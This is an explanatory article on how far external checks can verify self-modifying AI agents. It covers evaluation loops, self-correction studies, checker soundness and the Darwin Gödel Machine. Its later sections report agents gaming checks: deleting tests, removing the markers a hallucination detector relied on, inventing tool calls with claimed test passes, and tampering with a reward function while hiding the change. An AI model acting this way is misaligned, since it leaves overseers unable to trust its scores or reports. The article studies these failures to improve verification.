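# External checks as the limit of verifiable self-modification in AI agents

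## Self-modification and the checks it is measured by

An AI agent is a program that works on a task over many steps, repeatedly choosing an action and observing the result. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes modern agents as having two coupled parts. One is a foundation model, usually a large language model, whose behaviour depends on numerical weights set in training. The other is a scaffold (often called a "harness") of prompts, memory, tools and control logic, which gives the model context and carries out the actions it selects. Self-modification is any change an agent makes to these parts, to the answer it is working on, or to the procedure and criteria it uses to produce and judge such changes.

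Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO, from the early 1980s, stored its own problem-solving rules as objects that it could rewrite and test. Ren and colleagues repeat the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 criticism that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and pruned unproductive rules by hand. They conclude that self-improving systems need better internal evaluation. One could equally conclude that people could trust the results because the user was outside the program. In 2003, Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would need no such user because it rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), working systems use statistical approximations instead of such proofs, and even the most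 sophisticated still depend on external benchmarks and on criteria written by human engineers. A benchmark score can rise for reasons unrelated to improvement, so its value as evidence depends a good deal on who controls the scoring.

### The loop: propose, score, accept

Most self-modifying agents run a version of the general loop described in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026). In each round, an improver proposes one or more new versions of the system, called candidates. An evaluator, or grader, scores each candidate's output, and an acceptance rule, called the gate, determines whether a candidate replaces the current version. The next round starts from the version that was kept. In a simple coding agent, the improver could be the language model instructed to rewrite its own prompt, the evaluator a set of programming tasks with tests, and the gate a rule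 that keeps the new prompt if it passes more tests than the old one.

Checks on self-modification are often stricter than that. In *AgentEvolver* (2026), each candidate component is entered under an exact name and version, and the system may record a decision to keep it only if the version that passed evaluation is the active one and no required case failed. The paper treats admission, evaluation, adoption and later use as distinct events, since evidence for one does not establish another. It also acknowledges that a poor test or an unfair baseline is still a weakness even when all the records are in order.

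A gate can also reject changes that would have helped. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports an experiment in which three processes each generated 96 modifications to a Python problem-solver built around a fixed language model. The researchers then tested every valid candidate, adopted or not, on problems from the data-science coding benchmark DS-1000 that had not been used in generation or validation. A substantial fraction of the candidates reached the target. The gate had accepted only two candidates, and both reached the target. Two cases are limited evidence that the gate selects well, and it apparently rejected many useful changes.

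The withheld problems in that experiment served as an audit, meaning an assessment of the result that played no part in choosing the changes. The score that guides those choices is called the development signal. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) explains that the two are kept apart because data used to select a candidate cannot also serve as an untouched sample for confirming it. Published work often does not separate them clearly. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving and counted 60% that reported results on tasks unused for any selection. In a random sample that human readers coded, the share was 45%. The lower figure deserves more weight because the higher one rests mostly on an AI-assisted reading that proved too generous. In a slightly wider set of 114 studies, they found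 24 in which the researchers' own data showed development gains that carried over to an audit only partly or not at all.

### What an agent can change

The survey *Diving into Reliable Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), by Kaiqi Wang and colleagues, divides self-modification into five levels, from L0, the agent's outputs, to L4, its evaluation criteria. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, the survey matches each level to external audits and controls. The evidence must suit the component that changed, and the audit tasks must never have been used to select changes, checkpoints or training settings. (*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) has a similar-looking scale, numbered L0 to L3, but it grades how much evidence supports a claim of improvement.) Chen and colleagues draw on the five levels to define four broader kinds of change, which are enough to show how the burden of proof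 grows.

A task-local correction changes only the answer or course of action for the current task, as when an agent reads an error message and fixes a bug. Because the change does not last beyond the task, the only thing to check is whether the revised answer is better than the first.

A persistent change alters something that later tasks will inherit. Zhang and colleagues sort these changes by layer:

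- the prompt or context, where methods such as Reflexion store an agent's written criticism of its own attempts
- memory and skills, such as a growing library of reusable tools
- the model's weights
- the scaffold's code, which systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite

They regard code as the deepest of the four. Ren and colleagues instead stress reversibility. Scaffold changes are easier to undo, while changes to weights are slower and more lasting. In either case, restoring an earlier configuration does not reverse actions the agent took in the meantime, such as sending an email. The audit for a persistent change compares the final system with the initial one on tasks held out from development. The fact that an agent has retained a memory or skill is not evidence that it helps.

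A structural change alters the improver itself. A better final score does not then show that the improver is better, because the system it works on has changed too. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two starting systems, A and B, which have the same score. Every improver gains 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B. If a study observes an early improver at A and a later one at B, the later one looks better by 0.7, although the two are equally good. The appropriate audit is a swap test, which applies both improvers to the same starting system with the same budget and then audits what each produces. Of 26 studies that claimed a better improver, four had made this kind of comparison.

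The last kind, a criterion change, alters the evaluator or the definition of success, and researchers do this deliberately. Xing Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Grader?*, have an agent's skills and its evaluation metrics evolve together. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) uses a changing rubric, a written list of requirements for judging the agent's behaviour. An early version checks little more than whether the agent ran the scripts it wrote. By the seventh round, the agent must state which constraints it has satisfied and attach evidence for each. Chen and colleagues ask researchers who make criterion changes to report what changed, why, who authorised it, and the scores before and after on a fixed reference. This reference consists of labels, tests or human judgements that stay the same while the evaluator changes.

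### The claim in two halves

Tencent's *New Research on Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), which announced the five-level survey, gives its core principle as "no update should control the only evidence used to accept itself". This is because a rise in score is evidence that a change helped when the check is outside the agent's control, but if the agent can alter the check, that alteration could also explain the rise.

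Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tests, then deletes 30 of the 40 it fails and runs the suite again. It passes the same 60, now out of 70, so its score rises from 60% to 86% even though its ability has not changed.

A second agent might instead reach 86% on the original 100 tests. If its true pass rate were still 60% and the tests were independent, the number of passes would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about five. A result of 86 is more than five standard deviations above the expected 60, so real improvement is a much better explanation than luck. The score is strong evidence only because this agent could not edit the list of tests. Someone who sees only the two percentages cannot distinguish it from an agent that could edit the list, whose 86% would be worthless as evidence.

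A line of algebra separates the two explanations. Write *r*₀ for the score under the old check and *r*₁ for the score under the new one, and let *s* be the agent before the change and *s′* the agent after it. The rise that an observer sees is

*r*₁(*s′*) − *r*₀(*s*) = [*r*₀(*s′*) − *r*₀(*s*)] + [*r*₁(*s′*) − *r*₀(*s′*)].

The first bracket is the agent's gain under a constant check. The second is the effect of changing the check while the agent stays the same. If nobody can alter the check, the second bracket is zero. In the example, the first bracket is zero and the second is 26 points.

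The first half of the claim is limited to evidence because scores are noisy, and a loop that tries many candidates will sometimes keep one that was merely lucky. Chen and colleagues work out an idealised case in which a loop tries 99 changes that make no difference and accepts each one that beats the current score. If the errors in the scores are independent and follow the same distribution, the loop will accept about four changes on average, and its reported score will rise each time.

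The second half does not depend on cheating either. Some of the 30 deleted tests may have been faulty, in which case deleting them made the suite better. The new score cannot show whether this is so. To find out, someone has to use a reference that did not change, such as the original 100 tests or a person's judgement of the deleted ones. The claim may therefore be too strong if taken literally, because an evaluator could change from round to round without harm if a fixed reference remained to measure it by.

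Chen and colleagues call the general problem criterion drift. When a loop changes its own evaluator, scores from different rounds are no longer on the same scale, and they can rise solely because the criterion changed. Drift can also hide a real gain, since an improved agent may score lower under a seventh-round rubric than its predecessor did under a first-round one. Chen and colleagues consider a fixed external reference only a partial remedy. Requiring every new evaluator to pass the same reference test makes the evaluators comparable, but not the outputs they graded in different rounds.

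The difficulty extends beyond the evaluator. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, points out that a self-evolving agent may also produce the data it learns from and its own components, whereas most guarantees in learning theory assume that these come from outside the agent.

### Four senses of "outside"

In this claim, an external check is a test, program, environment or person whose verdict the agent can receive but cannot alter. This definition excludes any check the agent can write to. A check can fail to be independent of the agent in at least three other ways, and a system may guard against one of them but not the others.

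The simplest case is an agent with write access to the checks it is measured by. An agent working in a code repository often has permission to edit every file, including the tests, and researchers have measured how often agents use that permission. Separate accounts, read-only files or a grader on another machine can remove this access.

An agent that cannot edit a test may still be able to read it. Suppose a test requires a sorting function to turn the list 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. The agent can write a function that returns 1, 2, 3 for that exact input, and it will pass the test even if it sorts no other list. The test result is accurate, but only for the one case the test covers.

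An agent can learn to predict a hidden test, because each verdict reveals a little about what passes and a long loop produces many verdicts. Chen and colleagues describe a robotics study by Jiaming Wang in which the loop accepted a new skill only after replays, paired trials in fresh scenes and a held-out task. The evaluator for reaching movements used a spherical boundary around the goal, and the agent learned to stop exactly on its surface. The target task never succeeded in 123 rounds. The agent did not need to touch the evaluator, because the evaluator's criterion for reaching differed from the researcher's in a way that was regular enough to learn.

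A grader can be locked, hidden and hard to predict, and still pass the agent's mistakes because it makes the same ones. This is a particular worry when one language model grades another, but human reviewers can have the same problem. *Agentic Evolution*, by the Sico Team at Microsoft, reviewed nearly 100 studies from cognitive science, education and labour economics and found that ordinary, unstructured use of AI can weaken people's capacity to evaluate independently, often without their noticing. Whether this happens depends on the task and on how the interaction is designed, but a reviewer who works alongside an agent every day may be less independent of it than their formal role suggests.

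How much each kind of independence matters depends on what the check is for. A compiler's rules are public, and an agent can often predict line by line what the compiler will accept. This doesn't help the agent get an invalid program accepted, because a program is valid if it obeys the rules. It may therefore be enough to prevent the agent from modifying the compiler. A test suite only samples the behaviour that people want, and an agent that knows the sample can satisfy it while neglecting everything else, so secrecy also matters. Most checks on self-modifying agents are like test suites in this respect. The cases show which kinds of independence these checks need in practice, and the simplest case is an agent that revises a single answer.

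## Revising answers against a checker

An agent can revise its answer in response to feedback from the model itself, which rereads the answer and looks for mistakes, or from something outside the model, such as a program that runs the answer. Researchers call the first method intrinsic self-correction. They have compared the two repeatedly since 2023, and the results look less one-sided now than they did at first.

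### Self-critique and outside feedback in 2023 and 2024

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and then use the review to answer again, for up to two rounds. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 lost little accuracy on GSM8K, but on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, it fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The GPT-4 figures come from samples of 200 questions, so its first drop amounts to eight fewer correct answers, but GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 also lost accuracy on both sets.

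Earlier studies had reported gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues traced these gains to a stopping rule that relied on the correct answers. The loop ended as soon as the model was right, so the model could never replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Under that rule, GPT-3.5 rose to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, but even this figure overstates the model's ability to correct itself. Each question has five options, and being asked again implies that the last choice was wrong. A program that guessed at random among the untried options would fix half of the errors in two rounds, reaching about 88%.

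A fair comparison must also allow for the extra computation that revision uses. The simplest alternative use of that computation is to ask the same question several times and take the most common answer, which is called self-consistency. When three copies of a GPT-3.5 model criticised each other's answers to GSM8K problems over two rounds, producing nine responses, they reached 83.0% accuracy. A majority vote over nine separate responses reached 88.2%.

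In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 on tasks for which a short program can check any proposed answer. In Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers into an expression equal to 24. In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, it must find a sequence of moves that rearranges a stack of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names disguised. GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each kind, with up to 15 rounds of feedback from either itself or the program.

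| Task | First answer | Self-critique | Program answers only right or wrong | Program names the first error | 15 fresh tries, program picks | Most common of 15 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 14% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 42% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 4% |

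The last two columns use the same number of answers per problem. Sampling fifteen answers raised the score substantially when a program could pick out a correct one, but barely when the only guide was how often an answer recurred. In three of the four tasks, GPT-4 did about as well when the program told it only that it was wrong as when it received detailed criticism, and fresh tries without any feedback came close. The exception was Blocksworld, where naming the first faulty move raised the score well above what fresh tries achieved.

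Self-critique failed in graph colouring mainly because GPT-4 was a poor judge. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and accepted 25 of 382 incorrect ones, so it was slightly more likely to accept a wrong colouring than a right one. Stopping when such a judge approves is worse than keeping the first answer. In Blocksworld, it accepted about 84% of correct plans and 19% of incorrect ones, and self-critique helped. Poor judgement explains less in Game of 24, where GPT-4 judged expressions fairly well but its score did not improve (the fall from 5% to 3% is only two problems). Stechly and colleagues found that its written criticisms often contained wrong suggestions, which may have steered later attempts away from the solution.

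Outside feedback can come from a program that cannot recognise a correct answer. In Gou, Shao and colleagues' *CRITIC* (2023), models used a search engine when answering factual questions, a Python interpreter when writing programs for mathematics problems, and an automatic toxicity scorer when continuing text. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, ChatGPT's exact-match score rose from 32.7% to 40.3% with search, but only to 33.1% when the model had to invent the evidence itself. The interpreter made less difference. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with it and to 77.0% without it. For an older model on another set of arithmetic problems, revision with the interpreter lowered accuracy from 84.0% to 80.7%. An interpreter reports what a program computes or why it crashed, so it does not flag a program that multiplies where it should divide.

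The toxicity result looks the most impressive, but Gou and colleagues measured it with the same scorer that had supplied the feedback. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations would be toxic fell from 19% to 4%, whereas it rose slightly when ChatGPT scored its own text instead. The experiment shows that a model can revise its text to lower its toxicity score, but a separate audit would be needed to tell whether people find the text less offensive.

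### Self-correction in newer models

Later work is more favorable to self-critique. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, found gains with and without external resources, although the methods that used external resources were more consistent. Two 2026 studies help explain when a model's own review is enough.

Tianzhu Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 openly available models, some of them trained to reason at length before answering. Each model answered and then revised without new information. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 model settings on BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions), 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks what causal conclusions follow from stated correlations. Zhang separates two effects. Let *a* be the accuracy of the first answers, *R* the share of wrong answers that revision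 repairs, and *H* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*R* − *aH*.

Revision raises a model's accuracy only if *a*, its accuracy before revising, is below *R*/(*R* + *H*), where *R* is the share of wrong answers it corrects and *H* is the share of right answers it makes wrong. On GSM8K, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B corrected 48.1% of its wrong answers and made 4.2% of its right ones wrong, which raised its accuracy by 6.5 percentage points from about 80%. With the same two rates, a model that already answered more than 92% of the questions correctly would become less accurate by revising. This is one reason why revision can harm a strong model even when it helps a weak one.

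Other reasoning models in the study also gained on some tasks, but Zhang did not compare otherwise identical models with and without reasoning training, so the study does not show that this training caused the gains. Phi-4-reasoning-plus appeared to fail, going from 1,220 correct answers on GSM8K to 1,216, but this result is also hard to interpret because on nearly half of the problems its first attempt reached a length limit before it had finished reasoning.

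How easily the model can check the answer seems to matter more. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models SAT problems, where the task is to set each variable to true or false so that a logical formula is true. Finding such values is hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. Every model improved on a second pass. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%. Revision turned a right answer into a wrong one on at most 2.1% of the SAT problems, compared with up to 13.25% on two broader reasoning benchmarks. The strongest model gained little on those benchmarks, perhaps because it had already corrected itself while working out its first answer. The study did not compare revision with a majority vote over several first answers, so part of the improvement may come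 from having a second attempt. The newest model tested predates the flagships of late summer 2026.

*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) tests whether small models can find and repair their errors when given the correct answer, since a model that can't do so with the answer is unlikely to do so without it. In this setting, too, longer reasoning tended to go with lower accuracy, both for ordinary instruction-following models and for reasoning models.

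The 2023 conclusion that models cannot correct their own reasoning is therefore too strong today. But a model can improve an answer without giving anyone else good evidence that it has done so. In Zhang's data, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 381 wrong answers on GSM8K and spoiled 44 right ones, nearly a fifth of the answers it had initially got right. Zhang could tell which answers had improved because GSM8K comes with correct answers that the model could not alter, but a user who saw only the original and revised answers could not have told.

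### Why a sound checker helps

A checker is sound if it accepts only correct answers, and complete if it accepts all correct answers. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, and a sound and complete checker examines every try. The chance that five tries all fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the agent gets a correct answer about 83% of the time. Otherwise the checker rejects all five answers, so the failure is detected. More tries raise the success rate, and the checker still accepts no wrong answers.

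Now let the checker also pass one wrong answer in five. On any one try, the agent produces a correct answer that passes with probability 0.3 and a wrong answer that passes with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The share of accepted answers that are right is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.14) = 68%.

This expression does not include the number of tries. With five tries, the agent returns a right answer 64% of the time, a wrong one 30% of the time and nothing in the other 6%. More tries mostly reduce the cases with no answer, and about a third of those cases become wrong answers that the checker accepts. With the same checker, accepted answers are far less reliable on harder problems. If each try succeeds only 5% of the time, 21% of accepted answers are right.

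Checking an answer more than once can help if the checker's errors are random. If three independent checks must all approve, a wrong answer passes with probability 0.2³, and 98% of accepted answers are right. If the error comes from a missing test, all three checks pass the same wrong answers, and the share of accepted answers that are right stays at 68%. The rule for combining the results also matters. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, considers a checker that approves a particular wrong answer a quarter of the time. A majority of three independent checks approves it 16% of the time. Accepting the answer if any one check passes, as an agent does when it reruns an unreliable test until it passes, raises this to 58%.

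Real tries are seldom independent either. GPT-4's 16% success rate on graph colouring would imply 93% after 15 independent tries, but Stechly and colleagues observed 40%, presumably because some graphs were much harder for the model than others. The 68% also doesn't hold for an agent that learns from its rejections which wrong answers the checker misses. As such an agent makes more tries, the share of its accepted answers that are right could fall.

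### Finding answers faster and being able to reach more of them

Feedback from a sound checker can also reduce the number of tries an agent needs, and Lu measured by how many in an experiment small enough to enumerate completely. The agent has to repair a program that takes several true-or-false inputs and returns one output. The program is a tree whose inputs enter at the bottom in a fixed order, and each junction combines two values with AND, OR or XOR (true when exactly one of the two is true). Every junction starts as AND, and the agent has to choose operations that reproduce a hidden table of correct outputs. The checker compares each proposed program with the whole table. If the program is wrong, the checker returns a counterexample, which consists of the first row the program gets wrong and the correct output for that row. Otherwise, it accepts the program.

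Lu compared two methods of searching the same list of candidate programs. One submits them in order, while the other also records each counterexample and skips any later candidate that contradicts it. Skipping never discards a correct program, because a correct program agrees with every row of the table, so both methods end with the same program. Lu ran both on every table that a permitted program could produce, in four settings and with 16 orderings of the list, for a total of 36,864 paired runs.

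In the largest setting, with eight inputs and seven editable junctions, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 such tables. Submitting candidates in order took 1,094 calls to the checker on average, the midpoint of the list. When the agent used counterexamples to skip candidates, the average fell to 10.42 and the worst case was 35. Both methods solved all 2,187 tasks. Counterexamples save only calls to the checker, since the agent still has to compare the skipped candidates with its stored counterexamples. The saving would matter most where each check is slow, as with a long test run.

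Lu's search procedure does not use a language model, which may explain the contrast with GPT-4's weak response to detailed criticism. The procedure applies every counterexample to every later candidate, but a language model may not use the feedback it receives.

Letting the agent edit more junctions, by contrast, made new tasks solvable. When it may edit only the four junctions closest to the inputs, it can produce 81 of the 2,187 tables. A four-input example shows why it can't produce the others. Suppose the target is "(*a* and *b*) or (*c* and *d*)", and the agent is not allowed to change the AND at the top of the tree. When *a* and *b* are true and *c* and *d* are false, the target is true. But AND, OR and XOR all return false when given two false values, so the right half of the tree is false whatever the agent chooses, and the AND at the top makes the whole program false. The agent can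 solve this task only if it is allowed to edit the top junction, however much search or feedback it has. Lu proves the corresponding result for trees of every size.

Lu counts such permissions as part of the interface that decides which answers can be accepted, even though the table and the comparison stay the same. In an intermediate case, the agent may edit one junction by default and four on request. Granting all four by default then raises the number of tasks it can solve routinely from 3 to 81, but it could already solve all 81 by requesting the extra edits.

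Any of these changes could raise an agent's benchmark score, but they need different evidence. A claim of faster search needs a count of tries or costs on the same tasks. A claim of wider reach needs a task that the new system solves and an argument that no answer available to the old system could have passed. A long run of failures by the old system isn't enough, because it may only have searched badly. Wider permissions can also slow the search. When Lu opened all seven junctions, the average number of calls rose from 41 to 1,094 without counterexamples and from 5.56 to 10.42 with them.

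### What a compiler, a unit test and a specification establish

Whether a checker is sound depends on the claim being made about the answer. A compiler establishes only that a program obeys the rules of its language, which often include type rules, such as not passing text to a function that takes a number. Successful compilation is almost no evidence that the program does what its user wanted.

A unit test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. In Lu's example, an agent repairs a function that should return the item at a given position in the list "alpha, beta, gamma", or a default value if the position does not exist. One candidate repair guards against positions that are too high but not against negative ones. It passes tests at positions 0, 2, 3 and 4, but at position −1 it returns "gamma" instead of the default, because Python and some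 other languages count negative positions from the end of the list. The tests correctly establish how the function behaves at those four positions, but they are unsound as a check on the whole function.

Huang and colleagues call running the code a "perfect verifier" when the problem clearly specifies the intended behaviour, for example with unit tests. This is true only if the tests cover everything the user wants. Each counterexample in Lu's repair experiment revealed a little more of the hidden table, but this was harmless because reproducing the table was the entire task. With a partial test suite, the same feedback would help an agent fit tests that leave out some of what the user wants.

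A full specification states the correct result for every input in a declared range. Checking the lookup function at all eight positions from −3 to 4 exposes the faulty repair but establishes nothing about position 100. Exhaustive checks become impractical as the number of inputs grows. Lu's table for eight true-or-false inputs has 256 rows, and one for 40 inputs would have more than a trillion. A proof can sometimes replace enumeration. If a program uses only XOR, for instance, a checker can check every row at once by comparing which inputs affect the result with which ones should.

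Even a proof does not establish that the specification describes what people want. Tests have the same problem, and some coding benchmarks contain tests that reject correct solutions. Lu shows that checking alone cannot solve this problem. Suppose a person wants one of two outcomes, no answer satisfies both, and neither the agent nor its checker has any information about which one the person wants. A checker that must never approve the wrong outcome would then have to reject every answer. If the person states the goal once, the checker can apply it to any number of revisions.

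## An agent that rewrites its own code under a fixed benchmark: the Darwin Gödel Machine

A bad change to an agent's own code affects every later task and every later change, whereas a wrong answer usually affects only one task. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The system runs each rewritten agent on a coding benchmark and records its score, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires a proof that a rewrite is an improvement. The agent can edit its own code but not the benchmark, so the system is a good test of whether an outside check makes self-modification verifiable.

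### One round of the loop

A run begins with one simple agent, a language model with one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. The model's weights never change. The rest of the agent is Python code, and an archive stores each working version of that code with its score.

Each round starts with the choice of a parent. A fixed rule draws one from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few children. If an agent solves a share α of its tasks and has *n* children that can still edit code, its weight in the draw is

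*w* = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*).

An agent that solves half of its tasks and has five children has a weight of about 0.08. One that solves 40% and has no children has a weight of about 0.27, so it is about three times as likely to become a parent. Weak agents always have some chance of being selected, so the search can return to a version that others have outperformed.

A second model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement, written like a feature request to a software project. The parent implements the proposal in its own code, which produces a child.

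The child then attempts benchmark tasks in stages, because full evaluations are expensive. Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks in separate runs. SWE-bench Verified consists of problems reported in real Python projects, and people have checked that each can be solved. Polyglot consists of smaller exercises in several programming languages. On SWE-bench, a child attempts 10 tasks first, then 50 more if it can still edit code. If it solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140.

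At the end of each round, a child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. In the SWE-bench run, the best agent's lineage included two such drops, at rounds 4 and 56. About half of all children entered the archive. Entry is therefore no evidence of improvement, and the benchmark score affects only which agents have children and which one the researchers select at the end.

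### What the agent could edit and what it could see

The agent could rewrite its prompts, its tools and the order in which it used them. One early version overwrote whole files to make small corrections, and later versions could replace a single passage. Others made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best. The benchmark, the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents, and the instructions for o1's diagnosis were all outside the agent's code. The paper's ethics statement makes this boundary less clear by including "evaluation harnesses" among the things self-improvement could cover. But the description of the method defines self-modification as changes to the agent's own code, and nothing in the reported coding results suggests that an agent edited the benchmark.

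The limits on what the system could read were looser. An agent working on a SWE-bench task did not see the private tests used to judge its solution. But o1 saw those tests and their results when it diagnosed a failure, and its proposal went to the agent that wrote the next version, so information about the tests could have reached the new code. Zhang and colleagues recognised that an agent could exploit this by hard-coding solutions, but they found no sign of it when they inspected the logs and code changes by hand. Tests on other benchmarks are a more independent way to check for the same problem.

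### Gains, ablations and transfer

After 80 rounds, the best agent scored 50.0% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues then ran the first and best agents on the full Polyglot benchmark, where they scored 14.2% and 30.7%.

The full benchmark has 225 tasks, including those 50. If both agents repeated their earlier results on the 50, the score on the other 175 roughly doubled, from about 14% to about 29%. That is a gain of roughly 14 points, compared with 24 on the development tasks. Some shrinkage is normal when a search picks the highest of many noisy scores, and a score near 38% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about seven points.

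An ablation removes one part of a system to find out how much it contributes. Zhang and colleagues ran three:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Keeping the archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad edit became the starting point for everything that followed. The full system averaged 40.7% over three runs on Polyglot, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead there is unlikely to come from a single lucky run. However, the paper does not report the same spread for the ablations.

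The fourth row is relevant to whether the agent became better at improving itself. In that version, the starting agent made every edit, and the final score was 11 points lower on SWE-bench and 10 points lower on Polyglot. This suggests that letting the improver change helped, but the comparison is not a swap test, and Chen and colleagues do not count it as sufficient evidence of a better improver. The budgets also differed, since a full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, while the versions without a changing improver or an archive cost about $10,000 each.

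In the transfer tests, the finished agents ran in settings that had not been used in the search. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. This is the strongest evidence that the changes were general, since code written to fit SWE-bench's tests would have helped little on Polyglot. The reverse transfer was weaker: the agent evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score from 20.0% to 24.5%.

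Replacing the language model gave mixed results. On SWE-bench, the evolved code raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5% and o3-mini's from 23.0% to 33.0%. On Polyglot, it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score only from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%, a gain of about three tasks out of 225 in each case. Zhang and colleagues count these gains as further signs of generality, but differences this small could easily be noise. The Polyglot changes may have mostly compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini, the model that attempted the tasks during that search.

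### The agent that removed the detector's markers

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the same loop to reduce one kind of hallucination. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet's input included a very long record of earlier work, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and a plausible result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one example, it wrote that six tests had passed, although it had not run any.

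The detector relied on markers that the agent's code added to the record whenever there was a real tool call. A model that invented a call would imitate the record, markers included, so markers in the model's own text were a sign of an invented call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. For each task, it could earn up to one point for avoiding invented calls and, if there were none, up to one more for using tools whenever it called the model. The final score was the average across the tasks, with a maximum of 2.

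Over 150 rounds, the best agent that had tried to reduce invented tool calls scored 1.67. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool calls and then tried remedies such as deleting an invented call from the text when no tool had run. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications because it had stopped writing the markers that the detector searched for. The model could still invent tool calls, but the detector could no longer find them.

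While modifying itself, the agent could not see the detector's code, but it could see and edit the code that produced the markers. It had instructions not to change the markers, but nothing enforced them. Zhang and colleagues also found that agents gamed the score more often when the detector's code was visible, although they give no counts.

It is unclear whether the agent was trying to defeat the detector. A comment in the changed code describes the edit as a switch to a structured format, which is an ordinary reason to rewrite a log. The search would have favoured the edit whatever its purpose, because the edit raised the score. A researcher who looks only for signs of deceptive intent could therefore miss changes that make a check useless.

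In this experiment, a detector *D* checked agent *s* by reading the record *L*(*s*) that the agent produced and returning the verdict *D*(*L*(*s*)). The researchers kept *D* fixed and hidden, but the agent could change *L*, and so could change the verdict. The check was therefore not external, even though the agent never changed the detector.

The inputs to a check therefore need protection as well as the check itself. The agent has to supply one of them, the work being judged, because a test suite must run the program that the agent wrote. But the agent shouldn't be able to alter the other inputs, such as logs, timings and lists of which tests to run. Here, a program outside the agent's editable code could have recorded every tool call and compared that record with the calls reported in the model's output.

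The researchers could also have exposed the problem with a simple control, by making the agent process a response that contained a known invented call after each modification. If the detector reported nothing, they would have known, without reading the new code, that it had stopped working. Such controls need care, because the best honest agent deleted invented calls from the text, which also changes what the detector reads. Deleting them is a real remedy if it stops the agent from acting on false results, but the score alone doesn't show whether it does that or only hides the symptom.

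### How often models tamper with their reward

One case shows that tampering is possible but not how common it is. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on models that could edit their own reward. They first trained a model on tasks whose rewards were easy to game, at first through flattery and later by altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. They then gave it access to a mock-up of its own training code, including the function that calculated its reward. They had not trained it to tamper with this code.

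The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of these it also tried to hide the change. A baseline model without the earlier training never tampered in 100,000 trials, though it would have done so about 137 times at the first model's rate. Training on easier forms of gaming therefore appears to have caused the tampering, although it remained rare.

Even a rare behaviour can matter in a search that keeps whatever scores highest. If each new agent had a one-in-730 chance of tampering, a run of 80 rounds would produce at least one case about 10% of the time. At one in 100, this would rise to 55%. The tampering agent would get a high benchmark score, and the parent rule would make it more likely to be chosen for further modification. These rates are only illustrative, since editing a mock reward function is different from a model editing its own tools.

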